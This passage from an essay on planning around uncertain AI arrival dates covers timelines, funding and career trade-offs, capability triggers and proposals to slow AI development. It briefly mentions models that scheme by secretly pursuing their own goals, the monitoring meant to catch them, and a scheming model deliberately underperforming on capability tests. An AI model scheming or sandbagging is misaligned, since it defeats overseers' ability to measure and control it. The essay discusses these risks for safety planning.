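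Hobbhahn assumed no major breakthroughs and relied mostly on existing tools. He thought the laboratory should keep its models reasoning in readable text that reflects the real reasons for their actions, and monitor both the reasoning and the actions for signs of scheming (secretly pursuing goals of their own). It would also need safeguards that work even if a model is scheming and its reasoning can't be read, and security strong enough to stop anyone from stealing the model. The first AI that greatly speeds up safety research would then do much of the remaining work. He hoped it could do 100 years of human safety research in less than one year.

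A deadline of two or three years leaves too little time for some of this. Hobbhahn says certain security measures take years to develop, so a company must start well before they seem urgent to have them ready when it automates its research. One commenter objected that the plan leaves out governments, which might act suddenly after a frightening incident or demonstration. Another doubted that missing any one of the essential measures would very likely lead to catastrophe. Hobbhahn accepted this and said he meant that the risk would be higher than humanity should take. This weaker claim still justifies having the plan.

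### The case for late arrival

Some of the most useful things people can do take years to have an effect, such as founding a research field, training students or rising to a senior government post. Ord thinks people who work on AI risk may be neglecting such long-term work. He had thought it was too late to write another book, since a book takes about five years from the start of planning until it has influence. But he gives transformative AI only about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. His median estimate for when transformative AI will arrive is 2038, though according to Wiblin, who interviewed him in August 2026, he still can't rule out arrival within nine months.

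Ord's 80% accounts only for the risk of being too late. He acknowledges that safety work is also likely to be more neglected now than later, which favours immediate work. Allowing for both, he guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time.

Growth is the other big argument for planning for late arrival. Cotton-Barratt's second model assumes that work now attracts more work later, so adding 1% to a field today leaves it permanently 1% larger. With the median estimates, work on the later case is then about 1.5 times as valuable as work on the soon case. He thinks the truth lies between the two models. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* later modelled when to spend money and found that spending more now is probably better, even though funding for effective altruism had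 grown by roughly 37% a year. Money saved for a late arrival may also not be there when it's needed. One of the funders the paper named was the FTX Foundation, whose money disappeared when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, asks who should plan for which date. It compares full automation of AI research by 2027, 2035 and 2045, and gives different advice for each kind of work:

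| Who, and what they are trying to do | Arrival to plan for |
| --- | --- |
| Experienced researchers and policymakers, preventing an AI takeover | About 2027 |
| Funders, preventing an AI takeover | About 2035 |
| People trying to make the future better if there is no takeover | About 2045 |

Experienced people can start immediately, but a funder would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars well by 2027 because new organisations and researchers take time to become useful. The last group's work matters only if humanity avoids a takeover, which MacAskill and Taylor think is more likely when there is more time to prepare.

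The second row also relies on an estimate of how good the future would be without a takeover. They put this value 30% to 50% higher if superintelligence arrives in 2035 than if it arrives in 2027, mainly because a sudden early arrival could let a few people seize power. The value then falls for 2045, because they think China is more likely to be leading by then. Preventing a takeover in 2027 is therefore worth less than preventing one in 2035, and someone should prefer to work on the early case only if they can reduce the risk by 30% to 50% more than in the later one. The two authors' estimates of the value for 2027 differ about fivefold, and they admit they might have ranked the dates differently on another day. Their distinction between people and money looks much more reliable than these percentages.

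### Should a student take two more years?

The blog Multiplier applies this kind of weighting to a common choice. Someone could start a policy job in January 2027 or first spend two years on a master's degree, which would make them 40% more effective each year until the end of 2036, with no benefit after that. If AI arrives at the end of 2033, the median date in this example, they could work for seven years without the degree or five years with it. Five years at 1.4 times the effectiveness equals seven years without the degree, so the two options tie.

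The blog then replaces the date of arrival with the period in which the most important decisions about AI will be made, since some come before arrival and some after. It uses rough estimates from the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt and multiplies them by "leverage", meaning how much one person's work can affect those decisions:

| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage | Share after weighting |
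| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029 to 2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033 to 2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

Without leverage, getting the degree first narrowly wins, with 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63 points of importance against 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 for going straight to work. With leverage, it loses, with about 60 points against 87. The multiplier of 3 comes from a survey that asked a slightly different question and, according to the blog, could be completely wrong. But it doesn't have to be right, because going straight to work wins whenever work before 2029 counts for more than 1.2 times as much as work in the following eight years.

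The weighted shares describe the value of one person's next year of work. They would be the wrong way to divide the whole field's effort, because the leverage figures reflect how few people are preparing for early arrival, and that leverage falls as more people join them.

### What does a wrong guess cost?

Sarma and colleagues describe a common argument for preparing early. If powerful AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, companies may release dangerous systems without safeguards while governments improvise rules. If it arrives in 2050 after preparations in the 2020s, the apparent loss is some early spending on testing and expertise, much of which would be useful anyway. They also warn that poorly designed early rules can favour large companies over small ones, obstruct open-source development and slow defensive uses of AI. These harms are harder to see, because nobody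 can count the inventions that never happened. People can also justify almost any amount of precaution by appealing to catastrophe.

Planning for early arrival can also damage the field's credibility. Cotton-Barratt noted that if someone correctly gives early arrival a 1% chance, the possibility will look absurd afterwards in most of the other 99 cases. This discourages people from working on it, and a field that seems too confident may find it harder to get attention later. Ord expects some loss of credibility in 2027, because many people came to know *AI 2027* as a firm prediction. In the forum discussion, one of the scenario's authors explained that 2027 had been Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. When it moved to 2028, they kept the date because changing a nearly finished draft would have been a lot of work.

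The rule for dividing effort can also roughly indicate when a loud warning is worth the risk. Suppose a warning doubles the work on early arrival but, if the date passes quietly, reduces the work on late arrival by a quarter. With logarithmic returns, the warning helps on balance if the chance of early arrival is above about 29%, so it is clearly worthwhile at 50% and does more harm than good at 20%. The field can divide its effort using an estimate midway between Kokotajlo's and Erdil's and lose little, but whether it should issue a warning could depend on which of their estimates it accepts.

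A less confident warning loses less credibility if nothing happens. Ord suggests telling people that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. That statement would not be proved wrong if nothing had happened by the start of 2030.

### Acting on capabilities instead of dates

A plan can also avoid dates by saying what will happen once AI can do a particular thing. In laboratory safety frameworks, for example, the company names a dangerous ability in advance, tests its models for it, and promises stronger safeguards when a model has it. In a conditional pause, the promised response is to stop training or releasing models until the safeguards are ready. Under incident reporting, companies tell a regulator when something goes seriously wrong, which can reveal dangers in ordinary use that nobody thought to test for.

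These rules work equally well whether the ability appears in 2027 or 2047, so people who disagree about dates can agree on them in advance. Sarma and colleagues recommend this approach for safety and security, because an AI that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, even if no customer can use it. They suggest rethinking plans that assume a late arrival if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if it largely automates more than half of AI research. The first may be close, since models already finish week-long tasks about half the time. If the length of tasks they can finish at that rate doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach four weeks by the summer of 2027.

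It can be hard to tell whether a trigger has been met. In 2026, Anthropic said it might very soon meet its own threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI research, while Cotra thought it already had. The threshold requires AI to be the plausible cause of the speed-up, so people can disagree about whether the same company has met it.

Promising to stop is harder still, because a company that pauses alone may fall behind. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. According to the statement, the technical and governance tools for this don't exist yet. Until they do, a company that promises to pause has to accept that it may fall behind.

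Tests can also miss the moment. If the relevant ability doubles every 3.6 months, as time horizons have been doing, it grows about threefold between tests six months apart and tenfold between annual ones. A company also needs time to respond, so a safe trigger has to be well below the dangerous level:

trigger = dangerous level ÷ 2^((time between tests + time to respond) ÷ doubling time).

With three months between tests and three months to install safeguards, the company should act when a model reaches less than a third of the dangerous level. This only works if capabilities grow smoothly. A new training method that produced a tenfold jump in a few weeks could take a model past both the trigger and the dangerous level before the next test. More frequent tests would help with such jumps, but not with a scheming model, which might do badly on the tests on purpose.

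Sarma and colleagues warn against using triggers to set off automatic responses. AI has passed professional examinations and beaten tests meant to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They would rather use triggers to start a reassessment, though people could then explain away each threshold as AI crosses it. An automatic response makes most sense when it is cheap and easy to reverse, such as extra testing or tighter security, while a national pause is too large a decision to trigger automatically with a test score.

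### What can governments do with these forecasts?

Governments already plan for events they consider unlikely. Sarma and colleagues compare early AGI to a conflict over Taiwan or an attack like 11 September 2001, which defence planners prepare for without first agreeing how likely they are. The paper suggests starting with measures that are useful whenever AGI arrives, such as hiring technical experts into government, building the ability to test advanced AI, tracking its progress and setting up forums for international talks. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense mainly if AGI is close, while waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense mainly if it isn't.

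Different policies can also respond to different evidence. Security rules should depend on what AI can do. Support for workers can depend on what happens to jobs and wages, but governments have to build the programs in advance, because expanding unemployment insurance and retraining takes years of legislation and administration. Support for research should continue regardless of the forecasts, since stopping and restarting it is expensive.

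Sarma and colleagues also explain why officials often ignore forecasts. A minister who hears that there is a 20% chance of AGI by some date still doesn't know whether any particular policy would change that chance or the outcome. Conditional forecasts would be more useful. A government could ask, for example, how the arrival date would change if it restricted chip exports or signed an agreement with China. Forecasters can't yet show that they answer such questions well, but the answers would at least be relevant to a decision.

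A survey of foreign-policy experts suggests that few governments will be ready. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports 362 responses that the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, collected between April and June 2026. The survey asked about the state of the world in 2035, not when AGI or superintelligence would arrive. More than 80% of respondents expected the rules for AI to be more fragmented than coherent, and only 5% thought domestic institutions were keeping pace. Most respondents were North American, and only 39% considered themselves familiar with the technical side of AI, so the survey is better evidence about governments than about technology.

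More than 70% also thought that a serious AI accident would make the rules more coherent, and about as many expected the same from a binding treaty. In its summary, CFR calls an accident "the most likely trigger for change", which goes further than the question, because respondents were saying what would follow an accident if one happened. Still, a government that expects to act only after an accident can write its proposals beforehand.

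### Can planners change the date?

Policy could lower the chance of early arrival, which this section has so far treated as fixed. Suppose AI has a 50% chance of going well if it arrives early and an 80% chance if it arrives late. Lowering the chance of early arrival by ten percentage points would then raise the overall chance of a good outcome by three points. A reader in the forum discussion thinks the field does too little policy work of this kind and too much research on making AI safe, because that research is least likely to succeed in time if AI comes soon.

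The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes such a delay in detail. Unlike *AI 2027*, which was a forecast, it is a recommendation. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments act decisively to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan calls for a "verified slowdown", in which each side could check that the other was complying. The most dangerous stretch of development would take perhaps a decade instead of a year.

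MacAskill and Taylor point out that delay may prolong a dangerous period in which AI makes engineered pandemics easier but can't yet prevent them. An agreement to delay may also be impossible. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks one could be even harder to negotiate than the nuclear treaties of the Cold War. Much will depend on how many countries and companies are involved. In the Council on Foreign Relations survey, 46% expected only a few actors to be able to build the most advanced AI in 2035, and 54% expected the ability to spread to dozens. If the second group is right, an agreement between Washington and Beijing wouldn't be enough.

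Public opinion is less of an obstacle. In the Sentience Institute's 2023 AIMS survey, 69% of Americans supported a six-month pause in AI development and 63% supported a ban on AGI smarter than humans. Regulation that slows AI had 71% support, but when people were asked whether they opposed it, 37% said yes. Those figures add up to 108%, so the wording must have affected some answers, though supporters were a clear majority in either version. In a September 2026 CBS News poll, *Will AI harm humans?*, Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

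More than half of the researchers in a survey reported by Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, also favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. But neither group had to choose between a slowdown and cheaper medicines or a lead over China. Until governments agree on a slowdown, planners should treat it as a goal and keep preparing for an early arrival.
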